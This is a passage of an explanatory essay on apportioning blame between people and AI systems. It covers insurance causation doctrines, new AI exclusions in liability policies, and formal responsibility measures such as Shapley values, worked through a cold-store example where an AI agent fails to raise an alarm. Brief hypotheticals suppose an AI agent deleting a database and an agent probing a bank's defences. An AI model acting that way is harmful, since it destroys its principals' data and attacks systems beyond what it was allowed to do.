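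3. List the causes of each piece. Something that had not yet happened cannot have contributed to it.
4. If the same thing suffered damage twice, give the earlier cause the value it removed and the later cause only what it added.
5. Treat as joint only what remains.

The fourth step favours the side with the later cause. If fire halves the value of a $10,000 machine and water then destroys it, fire and water each account for $5,000. If water had come first and destroyed the machine, it would account for all $10,000. This difference follows from what each cause actually did, though it can seem arbitrary when the two arrive minutes apart.

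In the cold store, nothing that happened after midnight could change the cause of the first $200,000 under *Corban*, so that loss belongs to the open door alone. Sorted into the three classes from *Leonard*, the figures are:

| Cause | Loss |
|---|---|
| Open door alone | $200,000 |
| Missing alarm alone | $0 |
| Open door and missing alarm together | $800,000 |

If the customer's insurance had covered losses from open doors but used a clause like USAA's to exclude losses from AI agents' failures, even the Mississippi court would probably have let the insurer refuse to pay the $800,000, because the two causes acted on the same stock at the same time.

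Dividing the loss more finely by time would not help. If $100,000 of stock spoiled in each of the eight hours after midnight, each hour's loss still required both the open door and the silence, so an adjuster would have eight joint losses instead of one.

### Where the comparison with an AI failure weakens

Wind and water can each destroy a house alone, and they leave different marks, so Senter could look for a water line on a wall. The agent's failure to raise an alarm could not have spoiled anything if the cold room's door had been shut, and it left no mark on the stock. Warm air spoiled the food, and it did the same damage before midnight as after, so an inspector who examined two spoiled pallets could not tell which one an alarm would have saved.

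This is true of missed errors in general, whether a person or an AI system misses them, but it is less true when an AI system acts. If an agent had switched off the cooling in one room while the technician left a door open in another, the adjuster could divide the stock by room, much as Senter divided the outside walls.

Damage can also be gradual, since food often loses value before it becomes unsafe. On the facts given, the stock that spoiled after midnight was still worth its full $800,000 at midnight. Suppose instead that one $10,000 pallet had warmed enough by midnight that the customer could have sold it for only $6,000, and that it was worthless by morning. The carpet example suggests that $4,000 of that loss should be attributed to the open door alone and that the other $6,000 is joint. To make this division, the investigator needs a temperature history for each pallet and someone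 who knows what buyers would have paid.

The start of the agent's contribution is also harder to determine than the arrival of a flood, because it depends on what would have happened after an alarm. If the on-call manager would have needed an hour to reach the store, any stock that spoiled before one o'clock would belong with the $200,000.

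## AI exclusions in insurance policies

Since 2025, insurers have begun writing policies that exclude losses caused by AI. If an employee and an AI system both contribute to a business's loss, its policy may therefore cover one cause and exclude the other, just as many homeowners' policies covered wind but excluded flooding when Hurricane Katrina struck.

Before that, most policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses involving it like any others. Insurers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses nobody had priced. Insurers worry that AI can turn one mistake into many claims. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated camera system on a production line passes a whole run of defective goods before anyone notices.

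### Three wordings

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of Verisk, drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, which cover what a business owes to people it injures or whose property it damages. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional AI exclusions as *endorsements*, which are additions that change a policy's terms (reprinted in PropertyCasualty360, 2025). The broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another applies only to personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to products a business has sold and work it has finished.

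In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefit plans. It applies to AI used by "any person or entity", so a company could lose its cover because of AI that somebody else used. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* gives the full text. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes another AI exclusion, from Hamilton Insurance Group.

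| Insurer or drafter | Phrase linking the loss to AI | Which AI | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | "arising out of" | Generative AI | Injury or damage |
| Berkley | "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" | Almost any AI | Claims against the policyholder |
| Hamilton | "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" | Generative AI | Claims against the policyholder |

ISO defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". An agent built on a language model clearly fits. "Responses" might also cover a trained controller that only adjusts a fan's speed when the temperature changes. Berkley's definition includes any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which could describe a spam filter.

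*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April 2026. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-2026. Filings show which wordings insurers can use, but not how many customers have policies that include them. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

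### How weak a link is enough?

No court appears to have interpreted one of these exclusions yet. In July 2026, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that there was still no leading case. In October, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Predictions therefore have to rely on how courts have read the same phrases in older policies.

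"Arising out of" is the best understood causal phrase in these exclusions. Crawford explains in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) that courts require only a causal connection, not direct causation. The Texas Supreme Court treated the phrase as a but-for test in *Utica National v. American Indemnity* (2004). In *Taurus Holdings v. United States Fidelity* (2005), cities had sued a gun maker over the costs of shootings, and its insurance excluded injuries "arising out of" its products. The Florida Supreme Court applied the exclusion even though other people had fired the guns. The court required more than a coincidental link between the product and the injury, but not proximate cause.

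If courts read AI exclusions the same way, the exclusions could apply even when a person made the last mistake. Crawford imagines an email program that suggests a reply with a crucial typo. An employee sends it without checking, and the typo causes a loss. Most people would blame the employee, but the loss would not have happened without the AI's suggestion, so the insurer might not have to pay.

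"Attributable to" probably adds little. In ordinary English it suggests a closer link than "arising out of", if anything, and because Berkley joins its phrases with "or", the loosest one is enough. (Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes the ISO exclusion as including "attributable to" as well, but the endorsements themselves say only "arising out of".)

The phrase "in any way involving" does not literally require AI to have caused anything. Dubose and Van Houten (2026) warn in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* that it is easy to imagine AI being involved somewhere in the chain of events. Suppose the cold-store technician had used a chatbot to tidy up his handover note that evening. A claim over the spoiled stock would in some sense involve generative AI, even though the note made no difference to the loss.

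A court may not accept such a literal reading. Mondaq's *Judge applies well established rules of policy interpretation to narrow the reach* describes a February 2026 order about an estate agency that had used an architect's drawings to market a house. The agency's policy excluded "disputes involving" a list of wrongs such as theft, embezzlement and the improper use of funds or other property. The insurer argued that the exclusion covered using the drawings without permission. The judge read the list in context and held that the insurer had to defend the agency against the copyright claim.

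### The effect of an anti-concurrent clause without the words

The ISO exclusions do not contain phrases such as "regardless of any other cause" or "in any sequence", which insurers use in anti-concurrent causation clauses. But if a court reads "arising out of" as a but-for test, the effect can be much the same. Suppose a loss required both an employee's mistake and an AI system's failure. Under that test, the loss arose out of the AI, because it would not have happened without the failure. It also arose out of the employee's mistake, but nothing in the exclusion makes that relevant.

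In the Illinois case *Bozek v. Erie*, a pressure-relief valve failed and groundwater lifted a swimming pool out of the ground. The policy covered the valve failure but excluded water pressure. The trial court held that the policy's express anti-concurrent causation clause barred the whole claim, and the appeal court affirmed in an opinion by Jorgensen. An insurer could reach the same result in the cold store, although there the hazard (the open door) is covered and the safeguard (the AI) is excluded.

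If a policy has no express clause, policyholders can make a good argument from *Partridge*, the case about the filed pistol trigger. The home policy in that case excluded injuries "arising out of" the use of a car, the same phrase that ISO now uses for AI, yet the insurer had to pay. A California business could argue that its employee's carelessness is an independent cause, as filing the trigger was. The argument is weaker for Crawford's email, since the employee's only mistake was to send what the AI had written.

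The assault exclusion that ISO introduced in the same set of forms may also help policyholders. It expressly includes negligence in hiring, training and supervising the attacker, while the AI exclusions don't mention such negligence. A policyholder could argue that ISO knew how to exclude careless supervision and chose not to do so for AI. An insurer would reply that harm from a badly supervised system still arises out of the system. Berkley avoids this dispute by expressly excluding inadequate AI policies, procedures and training.

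### The policyholders' other arguments

Courts read exclusions narrowly, so Policyholder Pulse, which gives the policyholders' side, argues that AI's involvement alone is not enough to exclude a claim. The claim must "plainly and clearly" fall within the exclusion. Courts have found coverage where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct, or where a lawsuit combined excluded and covered allegations.

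Combined accusations matter most for legal costs. In the US, an insurer generally has to defend an entire lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it. If the cold store's customer sued over both the door and the alarm, the store's liability insurer might have to pay for the whole defence even if it paid only $200,000 in damages.

Policyholders can also argue that a very broad exclusion makes the insurance *illusory*. Crowell & Moring's *New York district court confirms insurance coverage must mean something* explains that, under New York law, this means the customer bought "no effective protection". In the case it discusses, a building contractor's policy excluded residential work, so the question was whether the contractor did enough residential work to make the policy worthless. A company that sells AI services could make a strong argument that an AI exclusion does the same. The cold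 store would struggle, since a policy that excluded AI would still cover a visitor who slipped on an icy floor. But the argument gets stronger as businesses use AI for more of their work.

Insurers also have a reasonable case for exclusions. Lam says that without them, underwriters might refuse to insure some businesses at all. The difficulty is separating AI from the other causes of a loss. Nick Studer, who heads Marsh's risk business, told analysts that where AI changes an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" to a loss. His claim is probably too pessimistic for cases like the cold store, where temperature records can show which stock had spoiled before the agent failed. It is more convincing for the $800,000 loss, which needed both causes.

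### The cold store with an AI exclusion

Suppose that the customer has insured its own stock under a policy that covers mistakes by warehouse staff and excludes losses caused by AI. (The store's general liability policy would probably not help, because such policies usually exclude damage to other people's property in the business's care.) Ignoring any deductible, the insurer would owe:

| Rule | Payment | Reason |
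|---|---|---|
| Cause that set the others in motion | $1,000,000 | The technician left the door open before the agent dismissed the reading |
| Predominant cause, if the jury chooses the AI | $200,000 | The AI's failure governs the $800,000 but played no part in the earlier loss |
| Concurrent cause doctrine | $1,000,000 | The open door is a covered cause of the whole loss |
| Anti-concurrent causation clause, read as in *Corban* | $200,000 | The earlier loss was complete by midnight, and both causes acted together on the rest |
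| Anti-concurrent causation clause, on the Fifth Circuit's reading | Possibly nothing | The stock that spoiled first was also in the room during the AI's failure |

Under the rule about the cause that set the others in motion, the insurer would look for an earlier AI error. If the agent had marked the sensor as unreliable several days before, the insurer could argue that the AI started the chain and that the insurer therefore owed only $200,000. The customer would answer that the earlier error was harmless until someone left the door open, just as the loose ground in *Sabella* was harmless until the pipe leaked. A court might decide that there was no chain, because the open door produced the high reading but did not make the agent misread it. A Florida court would then apply the concurrent cause doctrine and reach the same $1,000,000.

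The predominant cause depends on the jury. If it chose the open door, the insurer would owe the full $1,000,000.

This customer would probably recover the $1,000,000 under the concurrent cause doctrine in Florida, but could not rely on the doctrine in California, which does not apply it to property insurance. The insurer might object that the causes were not independent, since a missing alarm matters only if something has gone wrong. But in *Partridge*, the gun with the filed trigger went off only because the car hit a bump, and the court still treated the filing and the driving as independent causes.

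The $200,000 under *Corban* has the firmest support of the five results, because both parts of the loss fit the court's reasoning closely.

The zero on the Fifth Circuit's reading is the most doubtful figure, and $200,000 seems more likely even there. Even under *Leonard*, damage caused by the covered cause alone was still covered, and stock that was already worthless at midnight could not lose more value while the agent stayed silent. To avoid paying anything, the insurer would have to treat the whole night as a single event, as Nationwide tried to treat the hurricane.

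All the $200,000 results depend on the AI's failure having caused the $800,000 loss. If a court chose "nothing in the agent's place" as the baseline, the customer could argue that none of the loss arose out of AI and claim the full $1,000,000. The insurer would want the court to use the night watchman as the baseline instead, and would then have to show that he would probably have noticed the door.

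It is more plausible that an insurer would pay nothing when the exclusion applies to claims rather than damage. Suppose the store had liability insurance for its customers' goods with wording like Hamilton's, and the customer sued the store for the whole $1,000,000. The insurer could say that the whole lawsuit involved AI and refuse to pay even the first $200,000. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* notes that coverage often depends on how the person suing describes the claim. The customer might therefore mention only the open door, to keep the store's insurance available. That might not work with Berkley's wording, because it applies to "actual or alleged" use of AI.

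A business can also buy separate insurance for AI. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a policy from the start-up Testudo that covers businesses for property damage caused by reliance on AI outputs. But two policies may still leave a loss uncovered. If one covered staff mistakes but excluded AI, the other covered AI but excluded staff mistakes, and both had anti-concurrent causation clauses, each insurer could refuse to pay the $800,000 because an excluded cause contributed to the loss.

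## Calculating shares from a causal model

Under most insurance rules, the insurer pays either the whole $800,000 or none of it. Dividing that loss between the open door and the agent's silence requires a rule for sharing a joint effect, and computer scientists have proposed several. Each rule starts from a model of what would have happened if the door had been closed, the agent had spoken up, or both.

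### The cold store as an equation

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables with equations that show how some of them depend on others. The cold store needs only three variables:

- D is 1 if the technician leaves the door open and 0 if he shuts it.
- F is 1 if the agent fails to raise the alarm and 0 if it raises it.
- L is the loss in dollars, and L = 200,000 × D + 800,000 × D × F.

The last term adds $800,000 only if the door is open and no alarm sounds.

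To find out what would have happened otherwise, we fix one variable at a new value and recalculate everything that depends on it. Setting F to 0 leaves a loss of $200,000, and setting D to 0 leaves no loss. The equation works only from cause to effect. If staff had moved the stock to another room, there would have been no loss, but the door would still have been open.

A fuller model would also have an equation for F, with the agent's records, the store's setting and the developer's training as inputs. Replay experiments are one way to estimate it.

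### What counts as a cause in the model

*Actual causation* concerns what caused one particular event, as opposed to what usually causes events of that kind. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplifies a definition that he had developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let X be one or more variables whose actual values were x. Then X = x caused an event φ if:

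1. X did have the values x, and φ did happen.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and a set of variables W whose actual values were w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. No smaller part of X meets these conditions.

M is the model and u is the background conditions. The formula means that φ would not have happened if we had changed X while holding W at its actual values. When W is empty, this is the but-for test, which the open door and the agent's silence both pass.

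Freezing helps when a second cause would have produced the harm if the first had not, as when the engineer wiped the disk an hour before the AI agent's command to delete the database. Under the but-for test, the engineer did not cause the loss, because the agent's command would have destroyed the data anyway. We can add a variable for whether the agent's command destroyed anything. Its actual value is "no", because the data were already gone. If we freeze it at "no" and remove the engineer's act, the data survive, so the engineer caused the loss. The agent's command does not become a cause whichever variables we freeze.

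The answer can depend on which variables the model includes. In the muted siren example, the technician had muted the siren and the agent sent no signal. A model with only those two facts treats each as part of a single cause. But suppose we add a variable for whether the muted siren blocked a signal. Its value is "no", because no signal came. If we freeze that variable at "no" and have the agent send a signal, the siren wakes the caretaker. The agent's silence is now a cause by itself and the muting is not, which is the answer Wright preferred.

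Both models describe the same night, though one could object that the second relies on an impossible combination, a siren that is muted and sounds anyway. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern consider ruling out such unreasonable combinations, but then somebody has to decide which ones are unreasonable. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

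### Degree of responsibility

To distinguish a vote in a landslide from a vote in a close election, Chockler and Halpern define a cause's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before changing this cause alone would change the outcome. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

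In the cold store, the $800,000 loss already depends on the door, so k is 0 and the technician's degree is 1. The agent's degree is also 1, for the same reason. The two degrees can't be shares of the loss because they add up to 2.

Degrees of responsibility do not generally add up to 1. In the 6–5 election, the winning voters' degrees add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that the measure "does not act like probability at all". In its example, one voter controls eight votes and another controls three. If both back the same candidate, their degrees are 1 and 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

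The degree of responsibility is a useful measure of how much backup a system has. When the door is shut and the alarm is working, each safeguard has a degree of 1/2 for keeping the stock safe, because the other would have to fail before it mattered. If the agent stops raising alarms, the shut door's degree rises to 1, a warning sign that the store no longer has a backup.

Weighting the contributions does not turn the degrees into shares either. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses under two people's garbage, 900 pounds from the first and 100 from the second. They give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and propose weights so that the first bears more. But each load was necessary for the collapse, so by their definition both degrees should be 1. Their weighted formula also gives 1 to both, since each load is already critical without any other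 change.

### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* does produce shares that add up. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. For a harm, we start from a night on which nothing went wrong, add the failures one at a time, and record how much each adds to the loss. We then average over every possible order:

| Order | Open door adds | Agent's silence adds |
|---|---|---|
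| Door, then silence | $0 | $800,000 |
| Silence, then door | $800,000 | $0 |
| Average | $400,000 | $400,000 |

These are orders of calculation, so it makes no difference that the door really came first. In general, let N be the set of all n contributors, and let v(G) be the loss that would have followed if only the failures in the group G had occurred. The share of contributor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(G ∪ {i}) − v(G) ]

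The sum runs over every group G that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |G| is the number of contributors in G. With two contributors, both weights are 1/2. The agent's share is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (800,000 − 0), or $400,000. The open door caused the first $200,000 by itself, so the technician's total is $600,000 and the agent's share is 40% of the whole loss.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses H. Peyton Young's theorem that the Shapley value is the only method with three properties. First, the shares add up to the total. Second, renaming the contributors doesn't change their shares. Third, if a contributor adds at least as much to every group in one case as in another, its share in the first case is at least as large.

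The equal split comes mainly from the rule about names, and it doesn't show that the door and the silence were equally important. Neither affects the later stock without the other, so the formula cannot distinguish them.

The formula also works when either cause alone would have produced the harm. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values to share credit among language-model agents, and notes that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no marginal credit. This is true of whichever agent is added second, but the Shapley value averages over both orders, so an AI agent and an engineer who destroyed the same database at the same moment would each get half of the loss.

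Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to tort cases in which the damage from one act depends on earlier acts. The results seemed to fit some case law.

### Counting the developer and the store separately

The replay runs suggested that the developer's final training and the store's setting were each probably necessary for the agent's silence. If we replace "the agent" with those two decisions, the $800,000 has three necessary contributors, and each gets a third, or $266,667. The AI side's share rises to $533,333, even though the events are the same.

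If the technician's lawyer can split the AI side, the developer's lawyer can split the door side. Suppose that a spring on the door would have shut it, and that the store had decided not to buy one:

| Contributors in the model | Door side | AI side | AI side's share of $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door; agent's silence | $600,000 | $400,000 | 40% |
| Open door; developer's training; store's setting | $466,667 | $533,333 | 53% |
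| Open door; missing spring; developer's training; store's setting | $600,000 | $400,000 | 40% |

This problem is harder to fix than counting the stages of one failure separately. An investigator can merge those stages, but the training and the setting were separate decisions by different companies, and both belong in the model.

Counting companies changes the shares again. The store is normally responsible for its technician's mistake and also chose the setting, so there are only two companies to count. The developer's share rises from $266,667 to $400,000, and the store pays less because its two mistakes are counted as one.

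One fix is to divide the loss in two stages, first between the open door and the AI's failure to raise an alert, then among the contributors to each. This keeps the AI side at $400,000, with $200,000 each for the developer and the store's setting. This grouping seems the best choice here because those two events together caused the loss. But someone still has to choose the groups before calculating the shares.

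### Two errors that multiply a risk

In the cold store, neither failure alone could spoil the later stock. More often, each error is somewhat dangerous alone and the two together are much worse. Suppose prescribing software sets a patient's sedative too high, and a nurse forgets to switch on the monitor that warns of slow breathing. Compared with neither error, the software's error alone adds 0.04 to the risk of serious injury, the nurse's error alone adds 0.10, and both together add 0.60.

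The Shapley shares are:

- Software: ½ × 0.04 + ½ × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.27, or 45%
- Nurse: ½ × 0.10 + ½ × (0.60 − 0.04) = 0.33, or 55%

These look like measurements, but only 0.14 of the 0.60 comes from what the errors do separately. The other 0.46 exists only because they combined. The Shapley value gives half of it to each side, and other rules would be just as consistent with the evidence:

| Who gets the 0.46 | Software | Nurse | Software's share |
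|---|---|---|---|
| Half each (Shapley) | 0.27 | 0.33 | 45% |
| Both, in proportion to their separate effects | 0.17 | 0.43 | 29% |
| All to the software | 0.50 | 0.10 | 83% |
| All to the nurse | 0.04 | 0.56 | 7% |

A larger trial could measure the 0.46 more precisely, but it could not determine how to divide it between the nurse's side and the software. A trial compares outcomes with and without each error, and the 0.46 disappears whichever error we remove. To choose a row, we need a reason from outside the model. If the hospital had bought the monitors because it knew the software sometimes overdosed patients, that would be a reason to assign more to the nurse's side. If the developer had promised that its doses were safe without monitoring, more should go to the software.

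Friedenberg and Halpern describe the philosopher David Cooper's argument that some shared responsibility cannot be divided. He compares it to a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no percentage of the flavour belongs to any one ingredient. Someone who agreed with him could accept the 0.04 and the 0.10 but refuse to divide the 0.46. That is a reasonable description of the causes, but it doesn't help a court that has to order somebody to pay.

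Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, make a similar calculation for two self-driving cars that meet at a snowy junction. If neither brakes, they crash. Car 1 fails to stop 20% of the times it brakes, and car 2 fails 60% of the times it brakes. Even if both braked, they would crash with a probability of 0.12, and Mu and Najib attribute that part to neither car. Of the remaining 0.88, they attribute 0.64 to car 1 and 0.24 to car 2, because car 1 was more likely to stop if it braked.

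Better brakes can therefore increase a car's share of responsibility for a crash, even if the car never used them. This makes sense if the share is meant to reflect which car missed the better chance to prevent the crash, but less sense if it is meant to measure what each car did, since both did the same thing.

The result also depends on the baseline. Mu and Najib assume that cars outside the group they are testing do whatever makes a crash least likely. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead compares each action with a safe one chosen by experts, so different experts could produce different shares.

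Some researchers build the outside reasons into the formula. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a "responsibility tensor", a table of scores for each party, each harm and each dimension of responsibility, with weights for the dimensions. Suppose the technician and the developer each score 0.5 for causing the $800,000 loss, but 0.2 and 0.8 for how easily they could have prevented it. With equal weights, the developer's share is 65%, or $520,000. If causing the loss gets 0.9 of the total weight, the developer's share falls to 53%, or $424,000. The proposal requires the weights to be recorded, so the parties can at least see what they disagree about.

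*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues more generally that tracing who influenced a piece of work cannot determine who is responsible when a judgment that AI helped to shape causes harm.

### Blaming a group

Friedenberg and Halpern are interested in harms for which every individual has an excuse. In their example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if 10 or more of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die. Each fisherman correctly believed that his own choice would make no difference.

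They therefore start with the group. They ask how much less likely the harm would have been if the group had coordinated, and reduce the answer according to what coordinating would have cost:

group blame = (reduction in probability) × (N − extra cost) / N

N sets how much cost matters. Suppose the fishermen could have cut the probability of disaster by 0.8 at an extra cost of $200. If N is $1,000, the group's blame is 0.8 × 800/1,000, or 0.64. If N is $400, the blame is 0.4. Friedenberg and Halpern calculate blame this way for each subgroup, based on the best option open to it, and use the Shapley value to divide the total among individuals. If all 100 fishermen were alike, each would get a hundredth of the blame.

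The same approach would suit a case where 100 firms' AI agents all sell shares at once and crash a market. Each firm could truthfully say that its own agent made no difference. The firms would still be to blame if they could easily have agreed on a limit. They would be much less to blame if competition law or a lack of contact had made agreement impossible.

The cost of acting differently also affects an individual's blame. In another example, a seven-member committee rejects a good bill. For one member who voted no, switching would have cost 2,000, and her blame is 0.073. For a member with the same beliefs but a cost of 500, it is 0.120. On this approach, the technician would probably get more than half of the blame for the $800,000 loss, because shutting a door costs far less than retraining an agent. The low cost of shutting the door raises the technician's blame but not the door's causal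 contribution to the loss.

### Long sequences of decisions

In the cold store example, the harm resulted from one failure by each side. A clinician and an AI system that treat a patient together may make dozens of decisions, each in response to the last, so changing one decision also changes what happens later.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows how freezing can give the wrong answer. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a guest's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the guest dies. Halpern's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause because, if we freeze the assassin's choice of the wine, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the guest. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have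 changed the outcome.

Their own definition accounts for what each agent knew when it acted. In simulated card games, corrections of this kind changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the method. An AI agent that probes a bank's defences and adapts to them is in the same position as the assassin, and holding the agent's choices fixed in the model could wrongly put blame on the bank's staff.

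The revised measure also closes a loophole in Chockler and Halpern's measure. Suppose an AI agent deletes a database, and would have deleted it an hour later if it hadn't already. Saving the data would require changing both actions, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the agent a degree of responsibility of only 1/2. An agent that would have tried only once gets 1. The revised measure gives both agents 1.

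The Shapley value can create bad incentives of its own. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic prove that no method can have all four of these properties:

- The shares add up to the whole avoidable loss.
- Agents that contribute equally get equal shares.
- An agent that contributes nothing gets nothing.
- An agent's share never rises when it changes its behaviour in a way that improves the result, or leaves it as good, while the others stay the same.

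The Shapley value lacks the last property. Suppose that a manager and a planning program together waste $10,000 a week. Changing only her plan would eliminate all of the waste, while changing only the program's would save $1,000. The program's Shapley share is ½ × 1,000 + ½ × (10,000 − 10,000), or $500. Its developer then makes the $1,000 improvement, and the waste falls to $9,000. But suppose that changing either plan alone would now save nothing, while changing both would eliminate the waste. Each side's share is then half of $9,000, so the improvement has raised the program's share from $500 to $4,500.

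Triantafyllou and colleagues propose an alternative, *average participation*, which weakens the first and last properties. It never assigns more than the whole loss and usually leaves some of it unassigned. That might be acceptable for deciding which agent to retrain, but a customer with spoiled stock would want to know who pays for the rest.

A later study, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), examines how one decision affects an outcome through the decisions that follow it. It simulated a clinician and an AI system treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one failed treatment, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10. If she had chosen a different treatment at that step, the chance of success would have been 82%. About 54.4% of that effect would have come through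 changes in the patient's condition, and 45.6% through the later decisions that she and the AI would have made in response.

The clinician could perhaps have foreseen how the patient would respond, but not how an unfamiliar AI would. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest she should then receive 73.5% of the blame for her decision. The remaining 26.5% is the part of the effect that would have come through the AI's later choices, which they calculate with the Shapley value. Measuring the AI's and the clinician's effects separately would not have worked, because across thousands of simulated decisions the sum of the two differed from their combined effect by up to 95%.

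A court should not trust a calculated share more because it is given to a decimal place, since different causal models can fit the same records equally well and still give different answers about what would have happened otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues had to assume a particular kind of model to get a single answer, and they acknowledge that real cases often violate such assumptions.

### Comparing the system with a human working alone

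Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, avoid the Shapley value. They consider systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. Their baseline is the same person deciding every case. The blameworthiness of using the AI is:

δ = max{0, P(error with the AI system) − P(error with the human alone)}

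They then multiply δ by a discount factor for the time or money the AI saves, but they don't specify how large the factor should be. If the system makes errors in 9% of cases and the human alone would make them in 6%, δ is 0.03. A discount factor of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.024.

For a single error, they ask whether the human alone would have made it too. If not, the error is *avoidable*. If so, it is *inevitable*:

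| Type of error | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable, and the AI flagged the case | The human who decided it |
| Inevitable, and the AI did not flag the case | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

Qi and colleagues' main test used 5,863 chest X-rays, some showing pneumonia. A simple image classifier served as the AI, and a stronger one, ResNet-18, stood in for the human doctor. Adding the weaker classifier reduced the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.896 to 0.831. They counted 73 avoidable errors, 2 inevitable errors that the AI had flagged, and 83 that it had not.

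In their other test, GPT-4 replaced one of the two people who graded each school essay. The combined grades had an agreement score of 0.478 with the reference grades, where 1 is perfect. Qi and colleagues subtracted this from 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522, which effectively compares GPT-4 and its human partner with perfect graders. But their definition requires a comparison with human graders working without AI, and they report no such result. If two human graders would have scored 0.70, the blameworthiness would be 0.222.

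They object that the Shapley value may give more of the blame to an agent that does more of the work. Suppose an AI reads 9,500 scans and gets 1% wrong, while a doctor reads 500 similar scans and gets 4% wrong. The AI has made 95 of the 115 errors, or 83%, although its error rate is a quarter of the doctor's. If we compare each error with a correct reading, the Shapley value assigns all 95 of those errors to the AI.

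That is a fair count of what caused the errors but a poor guide to who performed badly. The human-only comparison is better for judging performance. The doctor would have made about 380 errors on the AI's scans, so using the AI reduced errors and δ is 0. The comparison's advantage comes from using the doctor as the baseline, which a Shapley calculation could also do. A δ of 0 also doesn't show that the AI harmed none of the 95 patients.

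The scheme also fits badly when an AI misleads a person it has referred a case to. Suppose the AI flags a scan as uncertain but suggests that it shows no tumour, and a doctor who would have found the tumour alone accepts the suggestion. The error counts as avoidable because she would not have made it alone. The rule therefore assigns it to "the AI that made the decision", although the doctor made the decision and the AI had referred the scan to her.

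### Responsible for something it could not change

The scheme holds the AI responsible for the 83 inevitable errors that it did not flag. Flagging those scans would have changed nothing, because the simulated doctor would have made the same mistakes. Qi and colleagues admit that holding the AI responsible may seem counterintuitive. They defend it by judging the AI against how it ought to behave, which includes always considering whether asking for human help might prevent an error.

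This is a sensible rule for judging conduct. The AI could not know in advance which scans the doctor would also get wrong, and a habit of staying silent will eventually harm someone the doctor could have helped. Similarly, regulators can fine a driver for running a red light even if the road was empty.

The rule fails as a measure of causal share because it makes the AI side responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, although only 73 of them would not have happened if the doctor had worked alone. A patient affected by one of the other 83 would be in the same position as the widow in *Barnett*, whose husband would have died anyway.

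Suppose the cold store's on-call manager lived too far away to reach the building before morning. The agent's silence would be an unflagged, inevitable error, and the rule would hold the AI and its designer responsible for the $800,000 loss even though the agent's causal share would be zero. The developer should still fix the agent, because another store's manager may live close enough to arrive in time.

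## How courts and jurors set percentages

A court that holds both sides liable has to divide the $800,000 between them, and a causal model cannot determine the shares. *Apportionment* means dividing responsibility for one harm among several parties by percentage. Usually a jury does this in the US and a judge does it in England.

For a long time, any carelessness by the claimant defeated the whole claim in most US states. By the end of the twentieth century, nearly all states compared the parties' responsibility instead. The American Law Institute responded with a volume on apportionment in its Third Restatement (Powers and Green, reporters, 2000).

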